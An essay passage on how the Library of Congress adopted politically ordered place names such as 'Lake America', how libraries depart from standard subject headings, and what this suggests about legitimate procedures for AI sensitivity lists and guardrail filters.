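The rule saves cataloguers a lot of work. The Board's database of foreign places held 14.51 million names in September 2024 (Zahniser, *Report of the United States Board on Geographic Names*, 2025). A cataloguer with a book about an Iranian village can look up its name instead of researching it, and other libraries will use the same form. The rule also keeps cataloguers out of many quarrels, because anyone who wants a different name for a river has to convince the Board.

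The Board's ordinary procedure gives cataloguers some reason to trust it. Congress gave the Board its present legal basis in a 1947 law, now part of the U.S. Code (2023), which reserves a seat for the Library of Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump Administration Actions* (2026) describes how the Board works. Anyone may propose a name. Board policy allows changes to U.S. place names to match local usage or to fix a problem, such as an offensive or duplicate name. If a feature crosses the Canadian border, the Board should coordinate with Canada's naming authority.

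The U.S. Board on Geographic Names also publishes its proposals and, in its *Quarterly Review List* (2026), invites anyone to support or oppose them. In the year to September 2024, its domestic committee approved 80 proposals and turned down 33. The committee declined a request to bypass Alaska's own naming board to speed up three changes.

The Library's rule is to prefer the Board's names, with exceptions. Fox (2026) quotes the rule, from sheet H 690 of the cataloguing manual, in *Library of Congress*, a post on the academic librarians' blog ACRLog. Under it, the Board's decision "is preferred over any other name forms" except for places in New Zealand, but "catalogers should also consult other standard authorities". LCSH also sometimes departs from the Board, for example by using "Great Britain" where the Board uses "United Kingdom".

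This arrangement has a weakness, because the Board does not always choose the name. Its policies do not apply to names that Congress, a treaty or an executive order has established. The Board only enters those names in the federal databases and announces them. A Library that defers to the Board therefore also defers to the president on any name set by executive order.

### The Gulf of Mexico and Denali

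On January 20, 2025, President Trump ordered the Interior Department to rename the Gulf of Mexico the "Gulf of America" and to restore the name "Mount McKinley" to Denali. The Interior Secretary directed the Board to rename the gulf on February 7 and the mountain on February 14. The Board had considered "Gulf of America" once before, in 2006, and had unanimously declined to approve it, according to *Gulf of Mexico naming controversy*. The Library deferred to the Board and so adopted a name that the Board had rejected when it was free to choose.

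The proposed headings appear in the Library of Congress's *Tentative Monthly List 12 LCSH 2 (February 13, 2025)* (2025). Subscribers received the notice at 8:30 a.m. on February 18, which was 10:30 p.m. in Tokyo, and comments were due the same day. An Oregon librarian forwarded the notice that afternoon (Lantrip, *Deadline today for comments for Library of Congress*, 2025).

The policy division replied to the objections on February 19, saying that the Library of Congress defers to the Board. In *SAC response to LCSH Tentative List 2412a, Gulf of Mexico, Mount Denali* (Joyce, 2025), a member of the American Library Association's Subject Analysis Committee took this to mean that the changes would go ahead. The Library approved them as proposed, with the old names as cross-references, and the new headings were in place by mid-March.

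The committee's letter, reproduced in *Name Changes for Gulf of Mexico & Mount Denali* (2025), makes several objections, including that the name was less than a month old and had no support in published works. Another objection is that the president's order applied only to the part of the gulf over the US continental shelf, up to the boundary with Mexico and Cuba, while the heading covers the whole gulf. One odd result was that the Library moved the Bay of Campeche, on the Mexican coast, from the broader heading "Mexico, Gulf of" to "America, Gulf of". Another was that it gave the new name to the heading for the gulf's military campaigns in the Second World War.

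The committee also argued that "Mount McKinley" contradicted the Library's commitment to consult Indigenous peoples, who had called the mountain Denali for centuries. The rules it quoted concern the names of peoples, so they do not strictly cover a mountain. But the reasons for respecting a people's wishes about its own name seem to apply to the name it gave a mountain too.

### Lake Ontario

On August 27, 2026, President Trump ordered the Interior Department to rename Lake Ontario "Lake America". In the order, he praised the United States as the protector of the Great Lakes, but trade talks with Canada had just collapsed, and he had posted that America didn't expect to do much more business with Ontario. About 47 percent of the lake lies in the United States and the rest in Canada (Axios, *Trump moves to rename Lake Ontario to "Lake America"*, 2026). The same day, the Interior Secretary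 told the Board to rename the lake "immediately" (Department of the Interior, *Lake America*, 2026).

The Library of Congress scheduled its own proposal on September 3, announced on September 4 that there would be no comment period, and approved the change on September 11. Its *Tentative Monthly List 09 LCSH 2 (September 2026)* (2026) changes the headings for the lake, its region and its watershed, and moves the Golden Horseshoe, the populous part of Ontario around Toronto, under "America, Lake, Region (N.Y. and Ont.)".

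The Library made matching changes to its classification, the system of codes used to shelve books. The Library of Congress' *Tentative Monthly List 09a (September 2026)* (2026) renames the class for the Canadian shore "America, Lake, region, Ont.", and its entry for the campaigns of 1813 lists Lake America among the places where the War of 1812 was fought. The codes stay the same, so libraries do not have to relabel any books.

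The Library explained the missing comment period by citing the 1947 law, whose stated aim is to standardise names "among the Federal departments". This is a weak reason, because the law was already in force throughout the decades when the Library took comments, including on the single day in 2025. The Library's heading "Great Britain" would also violate the law if the law required headings to use the Board's names.

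The Library could have given a better reason. If it will follow the Board whatever anyone says, inviting comments wastes people's time, and openly refusing them is more honest than allowing one day for them. But comments can still catch mistakes, such as an error in the scope of the gulf. The Library also had a real choice, because under H 690 cataloguers should consult other authorities, and Canada's naming authority had not changed the lake's name.

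### Routine, or obedience in advance?

In a March 2025 post, Fox called the Gulf and Denali changes "anticipatory obedience", a phrase the historian Timothy Snyder uses for doing what people think a ruler wants before anyone tells them to. Trump's orders directed the Interior Department and covered federal references to these places, but Fox knew of no formal instruction to the Library, which belongs to the legislative branch. The Library may instead have simply applied its rule.

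The choice of names fits the routine explanation. The Library of Congress (2006) was already telling cataloguers to take US names from the Board's database, with separate instructions for Australia and Canada. Fox herself calls following the Board "standard operating procedure". The one-day deadline may also have been routine. The ordinary list for that month, the Library of Congress' *Tentative Monthly List 02 LCSH (February 21, 2025)* (2025), had the same deadline of February 18, so staff may have added the special list to a batch that was about to close.

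The speed is harder to explain as routine. According to Fox, people normally have three weeks to comment, and a revision usually takes a few months. Some take much longer. The change to "Illegal aliens" took more than five years. The Library of Congress' *Tentative Monthly List 03 LCSH (March 2025)* (2025), a list of proposals from outside libraries, was open for comment until March 2026. "African American History Month", on a list numbered May 2025, became "Black History Month" in May 2026. The Library's move to a new computer system probably caused part of the backlog in the 2025 lists. But the Library still changed the gulf's heading in 2025, and in 2026 it approved "Lake America" ten days before comments closed on that September's ordinary list.

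These comparisons are slightly unfair, because following the Board takes less research than choosing a new term for a social group. A better test would compare the renamings with Board decisions that had no political urgency. In 2024, for example, the Board restored the Cherokee name Kuwohi to Clingmans Dome, in the Great Smoky Mountains, with support from local governments. If the Library usually adopts such names within a month and takes few or no comments, the routine explanation is probably right. If it usually takes most of a year, politics probably explains the haste. Researchers could check this for many places, because the Library publishes its lists and dates its changes.

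The date on the Gulf and Denali list is weak evidence that the Library obeyed in advance. The list is dated February 13, a day before the Interior Secretary told the Board to restore "Mount McKinley", so the Library seems to have proposed following a decision that the Board had not yet received. But the Subject Analysis Committee noticed that one source in the proposal dated from February 18, the day the list went out, so staff were probably still working on the proposal then.

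Internal records could show who asked for the special lists, who decided to drop the comment period, and whether anyone in the White House or Congress had contacted the Library. If someone had quietly given the Library an instruction, it would have been obeying an order rather than anticipating one. Emails of this kind from the Geological Survey, which runs the domestic names database, are public, including an exchange in which Zahniser and Tischler (2025) discuss how to answer the BBC's questions about the cost of renaming the gulf. No comparable emails from the Library's policy division are known to be public.

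The evidence so far suggests the Library would probably have adopted the names anyway but hurried for political reasons. Trump dismissed the Librarian of Congress between the two renamings, so the Library had more to fear the second time, and it allowed even less comment. This evidence is circumstantial, and an ordinary administrative explanation could still emerge.

### How the names reached other systems

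Legally, the Board's names apply only to federal publications. They travel much further because other organisations have deference rules of their own.

The domestic and foreign databases both had "Lake America" by August 29, two days after the order. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency announced the change to the foreign database (*NGA updates Lake Ontario to Lake America in official Geographic Names Server*, 2026). Google changed its maps the same day. Apple followed less than a week after the order (Axios, *Apple joins Google in renaming Lake Ontario to "Lake America"*, 2026). Rand McNally (2026), which publishes road atlases, said it follows the Board and prints the previous name in parentheses where there is room. The Associated Press decided to keep "Lake Ontario" (CP24, *The Associated Press says it will still refer to Lake Ontario*, 2026).

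| Organisation | Whose name it follows | What readers see |
|---|---|---|
| Google Maps | Each country's official source | "Lake America" in the US, "Lake Ontario" in Canada, both names elsewhere |
| Rand McNally | The US Board | The new name, with the old one in parentheses if there is room |
| Library of Congress | The US Board, with exceptions | "America, Lake" as the heading, the old name as a cross-reference |
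| Associated Press | Its own decision | "Lake Ontario" |

Some Canadian government websites showed "Lake America" because they took their maps from Google (Crellin, *Google Maps changes Lake Ontario to 'Lake America' in US*, 2026). Staff in those offices had not chosen the name and had probably never read the Google rule that produced it. Canada's naming authority had not adopted the name either.

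Organisations that receive a new name from another body also have to do the work of adopting it. The US National Weather Service had to update its maps, its documents and the software that all 122 forecast offices use, although many offices were short of staff. In *What changing 'Lake Ontario' to 'Lake America' means for weather forecasts* (Thompson), a retired weather official says the updates would not endanger the public but would take people away from more important work.

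Google's rule suits a shared lake better than the Library's does. Google's rule resembles a United Nations resolution that allows each country's name when the countries sharing a feature cannot agree on one. LCSH has a single heading for the lake, so a Toronto library that follows it gets the American name.

### The same rule under another president

In September 2022 the Biden administration announced that it had removed the word "squaw" from nearly 650 place names on federal land. The word refers to Indigenous women, and many Native Americans find it offensive. Interior Secretary Deb Haaland, the first Native American to lead a cabinet agency, said she felt an obligation to make public lands welcoming.

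Four days after the Lake Ontario order, Beege Welborn reposted the old Reuters report about this on the conservative site HotAir under the title *2022 Re 'Lake America'* (Welborn, 2026), adding only "Heh." The joke is presumably that people who welcomed the earlier renaming have no right to complain about the later one.

Welborn has a point. Many people who dislike "Lake America" would defend the removal of "squaw", yet both changes came from political leaders, and the Library's rule favours adopting both. An Interior Secretary's order likewise made "Denali" the official name in 2015. Anyone who wants the Library to follow the Board on "squaw" but not on the lake needs a reason other than preferring one result.

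The procedures differed. About ten months passed between the Interior Department's announcement that it would remove "squaw" and the final list of new names. During that time, the department took public comments on replacements and consulted tribal governments, and the Board voted on the names. Lake Ontario's new name, "Lake America," took effect within two days, which left no time for the coordination with Canada that the Board's policy requires. The reasons also differed. The policy already allowed the Board to replace offensive names, but "Ontario" was neither offensive nor a duplicate, and "Lake America" did not match local usage.

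Still, the 2022 procedure was less open than this suggests. Before anyone could comment, Haaland had already decided to remove the word, so the public could influence only what replaced it. A resident who wanted to keep the name of a local creek had no more say than a resident of Toronto had about the lake. Someone who judges by procedure should therefore consider the 2022 removals better handled, but not an example to follow.

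The Library could write this distinction into its rule by automatically adopting names the Board chose under its own policies and treating names that come from an order as ordinary proposals, with evidence and a comment period. Kuwohi would then go straight into the catalogue. "Gulf of America" and "Lake America" would need support from published works and common usage, and would probably fail for now. Changes to headings containing "squaw" would also go through the ordinary procedure, where evidence that people find the word insulting would support them. Supporters of the 2022 removals would have to accept that delay in exchange for a rule that also slows down names they dislike.

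The Library would lose some of the convenience of deferring, and staff would still sometimes have to reject a name chosen by a president, but they could point to a rule that predated the dispute. The present rule also leaves headings open to change with each new president, who can reverse these orders as quickly as Trump issued them. The House passed a bill in May 2025 to write "Gulf of America" into law, but as of September 2026 Congress had not enacted it.

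### Imported terms in an AI system

An AI developer can also defer to a government, a standards body or a supplier, and often should. No company can research every disputed island, and a developer who follows a published source is at least predictable. But the developer is still responsible for choosing that source and deciding when to stop following it.

If a chatbot took its place names from the US domestic database, a student in Toronto would have seen "Lake Ontario" in its answers on August 26, 2026, and "Lake America" a few days later, without anyone at the company having discussed the change. The developer could avoid this by using the Canadian database for Canadian users or by having the chatbot give both names.

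Sensitivity lists carry a greater risk, because an imported term can block an answer instead of just changing a name. If a supplier writes its list to satisfy China's keyword rules, a developer in Brazil who installs it may be protecting a foreign government's image. The developer may not notice, since suppliers can change their lists after the sale. A standards body will probably move more slowly and consult more people, but some of its entries may come from a government or a company, just as some of the Board's names come from the president. So developers need to know how an entry got onto a list as well as who published it.

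Developers could copy the Library's practice of noting each change in the entry itself. If they kept the source and date of every imported term, they could find a change they disagreed with and undo it.

Small companies cannot review every update, but they can hold back the ones most likely to be contested. For place names, a program could compare the American and Canadian databases and send any new disagreement to a person before the chatbot uses the name. For blocked words, it could compare two suppliers' lists and hold back new entries that appear on only one. This check would miss a bad entry that both suppliers copied from the same source, which is a real possibility because so many developers have reused Shutterstock's list.

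## When libraries and AI users can depart from the standard

Librarians who dislike a Library of Congress heading can use a different term in their own catalogue and keep the rest of LCSH. They have done this for decades. By 1981, a year after the Library of Congress introduced "Aliens, Illegal", Sanford Berman's library in Hennepin County, Minnesota, was using "Undocumented workers" instead, as Berman recalled in an interview that George and colleagues summarise.

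More libraries followed after Congress intervened in 2016. By November 2019, at least 30 libraries and groups of libraries had begun adding "Undocumented immigrants" to their records, according to Orbis Cascade Alliance's *Providing alternative subject headings for controversial Library of Congress subject headings* (2019), a discussion paper for academic libraries in the Pacific Northwest.

### How a library changes a term

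Libraries have three main methods:

| Method | What readers see | What the record contains | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a local heading | Both terms | Both terms | The disputed term stays on display |
| Replace the heading | The local term | The local term | New records and automatic updates bring the old term back |
| Change only the display | The local term | The standard term | The catalogue software has to support it, and staff still see the old term |

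The University of Colorado Boulder added a heading and ran a monthly script to catch new records. Yale took a similar approach in 2019 but later called it "not ideal", partly because the offensive heading was still visible, according to a list of local changes compiled by Kim, of the Getty Research Institute. Bard College replaced the offensive heading.

Some libraries can change how a term is displayed but not the record itself. *Text Mining Bibliographic Metadata for Inclusivity* (Bitter, 2024) explains that many libraries on one of OCLC's systems share a single copy of each record, so one library's edit would affect thousands of others. OCLC therefore lets these libraries upload a spreadsheet that pairs each standard term with a local one. *Problematic subject headings* (Cooper and McManus, 2025) describes how the University of Bristol used this feature to show "enslavement" in place of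 "slavery". Readers can see which term the library replaced and can search with either.

Replacing a heading in the records takes ongoing work, because each new record arrives with the standard term. SWAN's *Immigration Headings* describes how one consortium automated this. Its cataloguers import records without changing the standard headings, and software then makes the replacements.

A library may also have to act just to keep an old name. The National Library of New Zealand's software supplier automatically passes on changes to LCSH. When the Library of Congress proposed new names for the Gulf of Mexico and Denali in 2025, the New Zealand library would have adopted the American president's names if it had done nothing, so it created its own headings for both. Gutchlag told other librarians about this in *Proposed changes to Library of Congress Subject Headings*.

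### What a departure costs

A group of Harvard staff spent more than six months planning how to replace "Aliens" and "Illegal aliens" with "noncitizen" and "undocumented immigrant". The change took effect in January 2021 and covered more than 8,000 items, according to The Harvard Gazette's *Harvard Library ends use of subject heading ‘illegal alien’*. Rebecca Martin, who helped lead the project, said that not using the Library of Congress heading was "a really defiant act in a way". Harvard still planned to try the Library of Congress's formal procedure first for other headings, and to make local changes only if that failed.

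Groups of libraries also need time to agree. In March 2019, a librarian asked the Orbis Cascade Alliance to act. The Alliance wrote a discussion paper, surveyed its 37 member institutions and took a recommendation through two levels of approval. Of the 25 institutions that replied, 23 wanted a common policy, but the new terms did not appear until January 2021. The Library of Congress dropped "Illegal aliens" ten months later.

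A library that replaces "Illegal aliens" also has to change related headings such as "Women illegal aliens" and "Alien detention centers". In a 2019 survey of 40 institutions, George and colleagues found that some had missed "Children of illegal aliens" because it comes elsewhere in the alphabet. Others reported that automatic updates could undo their changes.

Local headings can also make it harder to search several catalogues at once. Suppose one library puts a memoir under "Undocumented immigrants" and another puts a similar book under "Noncitizens" and "Illegal immigration". A reader who searches both catalogues for one of these headings will miss a book. A mapping, a table that links each local term to its standard equivalent, lets software search for both.

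Mappings work best when each term has one counterpart. "Lake Ontario" and "Lake America" are the same lake, so software can swap the names safely. "Undocumented immigrants" is harder to map to the two headings that the Library of Congress adopted in 2021, because a book with only the heading "Noncitizens" may be about lawful residents. SWAN replaces the two headings with "Undocumented immigrants" when they occur together, but its staff must also occasionally check records that have only "Noncitizens."

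The benefit to readers is harder to measure than the work. In the 2019 survey, most institutions that reported a response had heard only positive comments, but mainly from their own staff. Bristol invited suggestions from readers through an online form and had received none. SWAN has better evidence, because it checked its catalogue searches and found more for "undocumented immigrants" than for "noncitizens" or "illegal immigration".

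### Two ways to keep Lake Ontario

On September 25, 2026, two weeks after the Library of Congress adopted "America, Lake (N.Y. and Ont.)", Canada's national library announced its own heading, "Ontario, Lake (N.Y. and Ont.)", which is exactly the one the Library of Congress had just dropped. In the notice, which appears in Librarianship.ca's *Library and Archives Canada adds “Ontario, Lake (N.Y. and Ont.)”* (2026), the library tells its cataloguers to stop using the American heading because the lake is largely in Canada and the heading should reflect the name Canadians use. The second reason is stronger, since only slightly more than half of the lake is in Canada.

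Canada could respond quickly because it already had its own list of subject headings. Its national library started the list in 1968 for Canadian topics that LCSH did not cover, according to Library and Archives Canada's *Subject headings emblazoned with maple leaves* (2015). The library follows American practice as closely as possible and departs from it only after reviewing the alternatives. For place names, it looks first to Canadian naming authorities, as Library and Archives Canada's *Canadian Subject Headings* explains. Canada therefore avoided deferring to American authorities on the name by deferring to Canadian ones, and it would face the same problem if a Canadian government ordered an unpopular name.

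Other libraries can download the Canadian heading without doing the research themselves. This gives a small library in Toronto an alternative to "Lake America" that it could not easily have maintained alone. The library still has to choose the Canadian list.

One librarian with the right software can depart from the standard headings. The editor of The Online Books Page, an online catalogue, who also writes the blog Everybody's Libraries, announced that he would keep "Lake Ontario" even before the Library of Congress had made its decision. His programs already revise some headings when he imports records, so he can have them restore the old name. They also convert local headings to standard ones, so readers can follow links from his catalogue to other libraries' books on the same subject. He points out that holding back a few changes is easier than maintaining other kinds of local terms.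 But he built these tools himself over several years, and few small libraries could do the same.

### Specialist vocabularies

A library that objects to many headings in one subject can add a whole vocabulary instead of changing terms one by one. Options include Homosaurus, the vocabulary of LGBTQ+ terms that the Library of Congress has recommended; New Zealand's Māori Subject Headings; and an Australian thesaurus for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander material, which the National Library of Australia began using in 2019.

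Such vocabularies can be much more detailed than LCSH. A 2022 study by Dobreski, Snow and Moulaison-Sandy found that LCSH did not adequately cover the identities in Homosaurus. The study is included in *Subject Headings*, UC SILS's reading list for University of California libraries. It measured LCSH against Homosaurus, so it shows that LCSH lacks many Homosaurus terms, but not how many of them an ordinary library needs.

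Specialist vocabularies have an advantage over purely local terms because cataloguers can label each heading with its source vocabulary, which lets other libraries recognise and reuse it. But a specialist vocabulary covers only its own subject, so most libraries would still need LCSH for everything else.

### Does a right to depart make a central choice fairer?

People can more easily accept a decision they dislike if they don't have to follow it. The Library of Congress could not have found a heading that satisfied both the Dartmouth students and Senator Cruz. But if other libraries can choose their own words, the Library's decision matters less to each side, and it can still keep one standard.

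Departures can also be temporary, with librarians returning to the standard where they find it good enough. OhioLINK, a consortium of Ohio libraries, had added alternatives to twelve headings by May 2021. A year later it replaced them with the Library of Congress's new terms, although these differed from its own (OhioLINK, 2022). The State University of New York's libraries accepted "Noncitizens" but kept "Undocumented immigrants".

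One objection is that the right is of little use to libraries without the staff or money to exercise it. Metadata managers told OCLC Research that most of them had no staff to spare for maintaining headings, even before adding local ones. Brooklyn and New York public libraries had a grant for their project, according to Brooklyn Public Library's *Change the Subject Project* (2022). But some libraries that use the default are content with it. Baron, Gross and Fox (2023), in *Did Libraries "Change the Subject"?*, report that 17 of 26 survey respondents who had made no local changes considered the 2021 headings acceptable. This group is too small to show what all the other libraries think.

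Shared lists are a partial solution. Bristol's librarians suggest that smaller libraries upload a ready-made list of replacements, and the Canadian heading works similarly. But a library that copies such a list is still relying on decisions made elsewhere, and should find out who wrote it.

Another objection is that many local lists could weaken the standard. Some of the managers consulted by OCLC Research feared that local fixes would reduce the pressure to improve LCSH, while a librarian in the Orbis Cascade discussion hoped that enough local changes would push the Library of Congress to act. It is unclear who was right, because the Library replaced the heading "Illegal aliens" after dozens of libraries had departed from it, but also after the government had changed.

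A colleague in the same discussion worried about a slippery slope, because someone had already asked for "Myanmar" in place of the official "Burma". How many terms get changed seems to depend on the library. Bristol found only a handful of headings it needed to replace, while Deschutes Public Library, according to Kim's list, changed 185 terms besides those related to "Illegal aliens".

The hardest problem is that the library makes the choice, and its readers have to live with it. Letting libraries depart from the standard spreads power among more institutions, but readers benefit only if their own library listens to them. A library that may show "Undocumented immigrants" may also go back to "Illegal aliens", and an immigrant in that town would have no more say than before. Supporters of local departure have to accept both results or explain which departures the standard should forbid.

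### Who can change an AI filter

A user can change a chatbot's wording more easily than a reader can change a library's subject heading. Someone who asks for "undocumented immigrants" instead of "illegal immigrants" will usually get it. But asking does not help much when a separate guardrail model blocks the answer, because that model applies the developer's policy. The user can rephrase the question or try another product, often without knowing what caused the refusal.

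A business that builds a product on someone else's model usually has more control. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, the company sets the outer limits on Claude's behaviour, business customers can adjust that behaviour within those limits, and users can adjust it further where the business allows. Like a library, the business makes choices for people who may never learn of them.

Adjustable filters often offer much coarser control than a library's local heading. A medical company that switches Qwen3Guard to loose mode to let its chatbot explain how to examine a wart also lets through "controversial" text on every other subject. Neither mode would help a news company whose chatbot needs to discuss the sentence about asylum and the Democratic Party, which the model labelled "unsafe". That company would need a different filter or an exception.

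Some newer models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, let the business write the policy itself. This is closer to how a library can change one heading without affecting the others, but a change to a model's policy can affect more than intended. When Chance and Chang told ShieldGemma that reclaimed slurs were allowed, it also became more lenient towards derogatory ones.

A setting also helps only if somebody uses it. Hydro One, an electricity company, and Ontario's public liquor retailer both showed "Lake America" on their websites in 2026. Money.ca attributes such cases to organisations embedding maps with the default settings. AI suppliers should expect many customers to keep the defaults too, so letting customers change a bad default does not excuse it.

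Developers who run an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, have the most freedom. They can remove or replace the guardrail model, write new instructions and train the model further, but they need computing power and expertise, and they become responsible for preventing harm. The same freedom lets someone remove protections against helping with weapons. A bad local heading makes a book harder to find, so libraries can tolerate almost any departure from the standard, but AI developers have good reason to set some limits that their customers can't change.

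### Why no setting can undo a training-data filter

During training, a model's parameters change slightly in response to each piece of text, so a page that a filter removes beforehand never affects them. A setting in the finished product can change the model's instructions or let more of its answers through, but it cannot supply what the model did not learn.

Suppose a developer trains a model only on C4, whose blocklist removed some harmless pages about same-sex marriage. If a business uses that model in a chatbot and turns off every filter, the chatbot can still answer some questions about the subject, because the blocklist did not remove every page about it. But the answers will be based on the pages that remained, and neither the business nor its users can tell which facts or points of view are missing.

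Users and developers can also fill the gaps in other ways. A user can paste a missing document into the prompt, which helps only in that conversation. A developer with the model's parameters can train it on more text, though this may take a lot of text, as O'Brien and colleagues found with their filtered biology documents. Scattered gaps left by a word list would probably be easier to fill, since much of the same information survives elsewhere. A developer training a new model can avoid the problem by using the version of C4 without the blocklist.

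A permanent filter is useful for keeping anyone from learning how to make a biological weapon. When the filter reflects a disputed view about sex, politics or a group's name, permanence is a serious drawback because people who disagree cannot reverse the filtering in their own copy. Developers can make it easier to depart from the standard by handling such disputes in the product's instructions and adjustable filters, and by keeping the unfiltered text in case they change their minds.

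## What would make the procedure for an AI sensitivity list legitimate

People who cannot change a filter have to live with the developer's judgment about which words are sensitive. Whether they have good reason to accept it depends largely on how the developer reached it.

Here, a procedure is legitimate if people who dislike a result could still reasonably accept it because of how it was reached. A team that loses on a disputed penalty can accept the result if the referee applied the usual rules and had no stake in the match. The standard is what people could reasonably accept, rather than what they do accept, because some people accept a result only when they win, and others put up with a bad procedure only because nobody has told them about it.

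A legitimate decision can be incorrect. When the Library of Congress refused in 2014 to replace "Illegal aliens", it may have kept the wrong term, but it gave the students a reason they could check and dispute. A decision can also be legal without being legitimate. Nobody has shown that the Library broke a law by adopting "Lake America" without a comment period, but a Canadian who objected had no chance to persuade anyone.

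Developers usually act within the law when they decide how to treat a contested term, but they can seldom prove that their treatment is correct. They can realistically aim for legitimacy.

### Four conditions from health care

In the 1990s the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin studied a similar problem in health insurance. An insurer cannot pay for everything, and people who agree on that still disagree about whether a costly drug for a few patients should come before cheaper care for many. No principle that everybody accepts settles such cases, so Daniels and Sabin asked what would make a refusal fair to the patient who loses. They set four conditions:

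1. Publicity: the insurer makes its decisions and its reasons public.
2. Relevance: the reasons explain how the insurer is trying to meet the varied needs of everyone it covers with limited resources, in terms that fair-minded people would consider relevant.
3. Appeal and revision: patients can challenge a decision, and the insurer can change it.
4. Enforcement: voluntary or public regulation makes sure that the insurer meets the other three conditions.

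The conditions need some adjustment for a sensitivity list. A patient usually learns that the insurer has refused a drug, while a chatbot's user cannot see what a filter removed before training. A developer therefore has to publish its decisions without waiting for complaints. An insurer can also justify a refusal by its limited budget, because money spent on one patient can't be spent on another. Removing a page about breastfeeding doesn't free up anything comparable, so to give a relevant reason for an entry, the developer has to identify the harm that the entry prevents and show that this harm outweighs the loss of useful text.

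Critics of the conditions object that somebody has to decide who is fair-minded, and that person could dismiss opponents by saying they aren't. The proposal to keep representatives of harmful organisations off library advisory groups carries this risk. Judging the reason instead of the person who gives it helps. For example, if someone reports that a word appears in many threats, anyone who doubts it can look at the threats.

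Another criticism is that the conditions give the people affected no part in the original decision. Three managers could satisfy all four conditions by choosing the words in private, publishing their reasons and hearing appeals. A procedure for contested terms should therefore also let the people affected comment before the words are chosen.

China's standard shows why relevance matters. It partly meets the other three conditions, but a person who thinks the government deserves criticism has no reason to accept "harming the national image" as grounds for blocking a word. Publishing all the keywords would make that problem easier to see but wouldn't solve it. Relevance is also the vaguest of the four conditions, and honest people can disagree about whether a reason meets it.

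### A procedure for adding a word

A developer could turn the conditions into nine requirements. The first is to publish the list, or just a description of a category when its entries would help people do harm. For a guardrail model, the developer would publish the written policy and the score at which the product blocks text.

Each entry needs a reason, a source and a description of what the system does when it finds the word. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post Containing Pictures of* (2023) describes a useful minimum. Before the company adds a slur to its lists, staff must collect and assess at least 50 pieces of content that contain it. A developer should draw such a sample at random, because someone who wants to ban a word can easily find 50 offensive uses of it.

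In a legitimate procedure, a named decider takes responsibility for each entry on the list. Naming an office instead of individuals is enough, and it protects staff from harassment. The office also has to answer for choices it has handed to others. For example, Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term "shaheed" (شهيد)* (2024) explains that the company won't consider taking a group off its list of dangerous organisations while the group is on certain US government lists. People outside the United States could reasonably ask Meta to defend this deference to the US government.

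The developer then announces the proposed entry, takes comments for about a month and publishes a reasoned reply. It can sort the comments by argument and answer each argument once, so 300 copies of the same email need only one answer.

An appeal should go to somebody who did not make the decision. The Chinese standard applies this idea on a small scale by barring anyone who labels training data from also reviewing it in the same task, according to CSET's translation. A user should be able to appeal on the grounds that the system misapplied an entry or that the entry should not exist. Without the second ground, a user would lose whenever the system correctly found a word that should never have been on the list.

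The Living Library summarises a proposal for AI companies to build internal courts, whose rulings would gradually clarify vague rules. Such a court could work quickly and see confidential material, but its judges would depend on the company whose decisions they review. The court would suit routine appeals better than disputes over whether a political term belongs on the list.

Every entry also needs a review date, after which it lapses unless the decider renews it with current evidence. A review that starts only when somebody complains will miss entries that users don't know about.

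A public log of outside requests would record who asked for a change, what they wanted and what the developer did. Governments have an interest in AI answers. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) describes how the US Federal Trade Commission sought comments in July 2026 on a proposed policy statement about ideological distortions in them. The commission made that request publicly, but an official might make one privately by phone. Meta's public policy and communications teams review each proposed slur with government regulation in mind, so a log could show whether officials had influenced the choice.

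Companies can keep part of such a record. Turner (2026) reports in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* that Meta now notifies nearly all users whose posts it restricts for violating local law. Those notices cover individual posts, but a log would also cover changes to the list.

Finally, the developer tests each entry for missed harm and for over-flagging, and publishes the results by group. Testing for only one of these errors can lead to more of the other. In the audit by Stranisci and colleagues, the guardrail model MD-Judge classified as toxic or demeaning 2,948 sentences that none of the four training-data filters had flagged. Some of these are probably false alarms, but a developer who looked only for over-flagging would not have examined them.

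Library experience bears on some of these requirements more than others:

| Requirement | Evidence from cataloguing | Borrow | Avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public list | Works | A free list that keeps old terms and dates of change | Changes that bypass the public lists |
| Reason and source | Mixed | Sources in every proposal | Explaining only the rejections |
| Named decider | Works | One office responsible for every term | Deferring to a body that must follow orders |
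| Notice and comment | Mixed | About a month to respond | One-day deadlines and formats only specialists understand |
| Reasoned reply | Mostly fails | Published reasons for rejections | Counting emails instead of answering them |
| Appeal | Mostly fails | A chance to resubmit with new evidence | Sending the appeal to the same office |
| Review date | No evidence | Nothing | Waiting for a scandal |
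| Log of outside requests | No evidence | Nothing | Years of silence after political pressure |
| Tests for both errors | No evidence | Nothing | Treating a well-sourced word as a tested filter |

The Library's record is best on openness and weakest on what happens after somebody objects. For appeals, social media offers better evidence.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Users of Facebook and Instagram can appeal to the Oversight Board when Meta removes a post or leaves one up. The Board takes only a small number of cases. Its decision on a post binds Meta, but its policy recommendations do not. When Meta asks the Board for advice on a policy, Meta must respond publicly to the advice within 60 days, as the Board explained when it took up the word "shaheed".

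"Shaheed" is an Arabic honorific that English speakers often translate as "martyr". People use it for those who die in war, accidents or natural disasters, and some Muslim families use it as a name. Meta removed every post that applied the word to a person on its list of dangerous individuals, including news reports and condemnations. The company told the Board that the word probably accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms. Its staff began reconsidering the rule in 2020 but could not agree, so Meta asked the Board in February 2023.

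In March 2024 the Oversight Board advised Meta to end the blanket ban, which it found had most affected speakers of Arabic and of languages that borrow the word. The Board said Meta should remove a post containing the word only if the post broke another rule or included one of three signals of violence: a picture of a weapon, a statement of intent to carry or use one (or a call for others to do so), or a reference to an event that Meta had designated, such as a terrorist attack. It said news reports, neutral discussion and condemnation should stay up even then.

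Meta had proposed six signals, including military language and references to looting or arson. It tested the Board's shorter list of three on real posts from several countries and found that these caught the most potentially harmful content without removing too much else. In July 2024 it agreed to adopt them. A procedure for contested terms should encourage institutions that disagree to find questions a test can help answer, as Meta and the Board did.

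The Board asked Meta how many entries its list of dangerous organisations and individuals contained, and how accurate its automated systems were in different languages. Meta declined to give the totals, saying that people could misinterpret them without the full list. It also declined to share accuracy by language. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the new rule has ended the unequal treatment of Arabic speakers.

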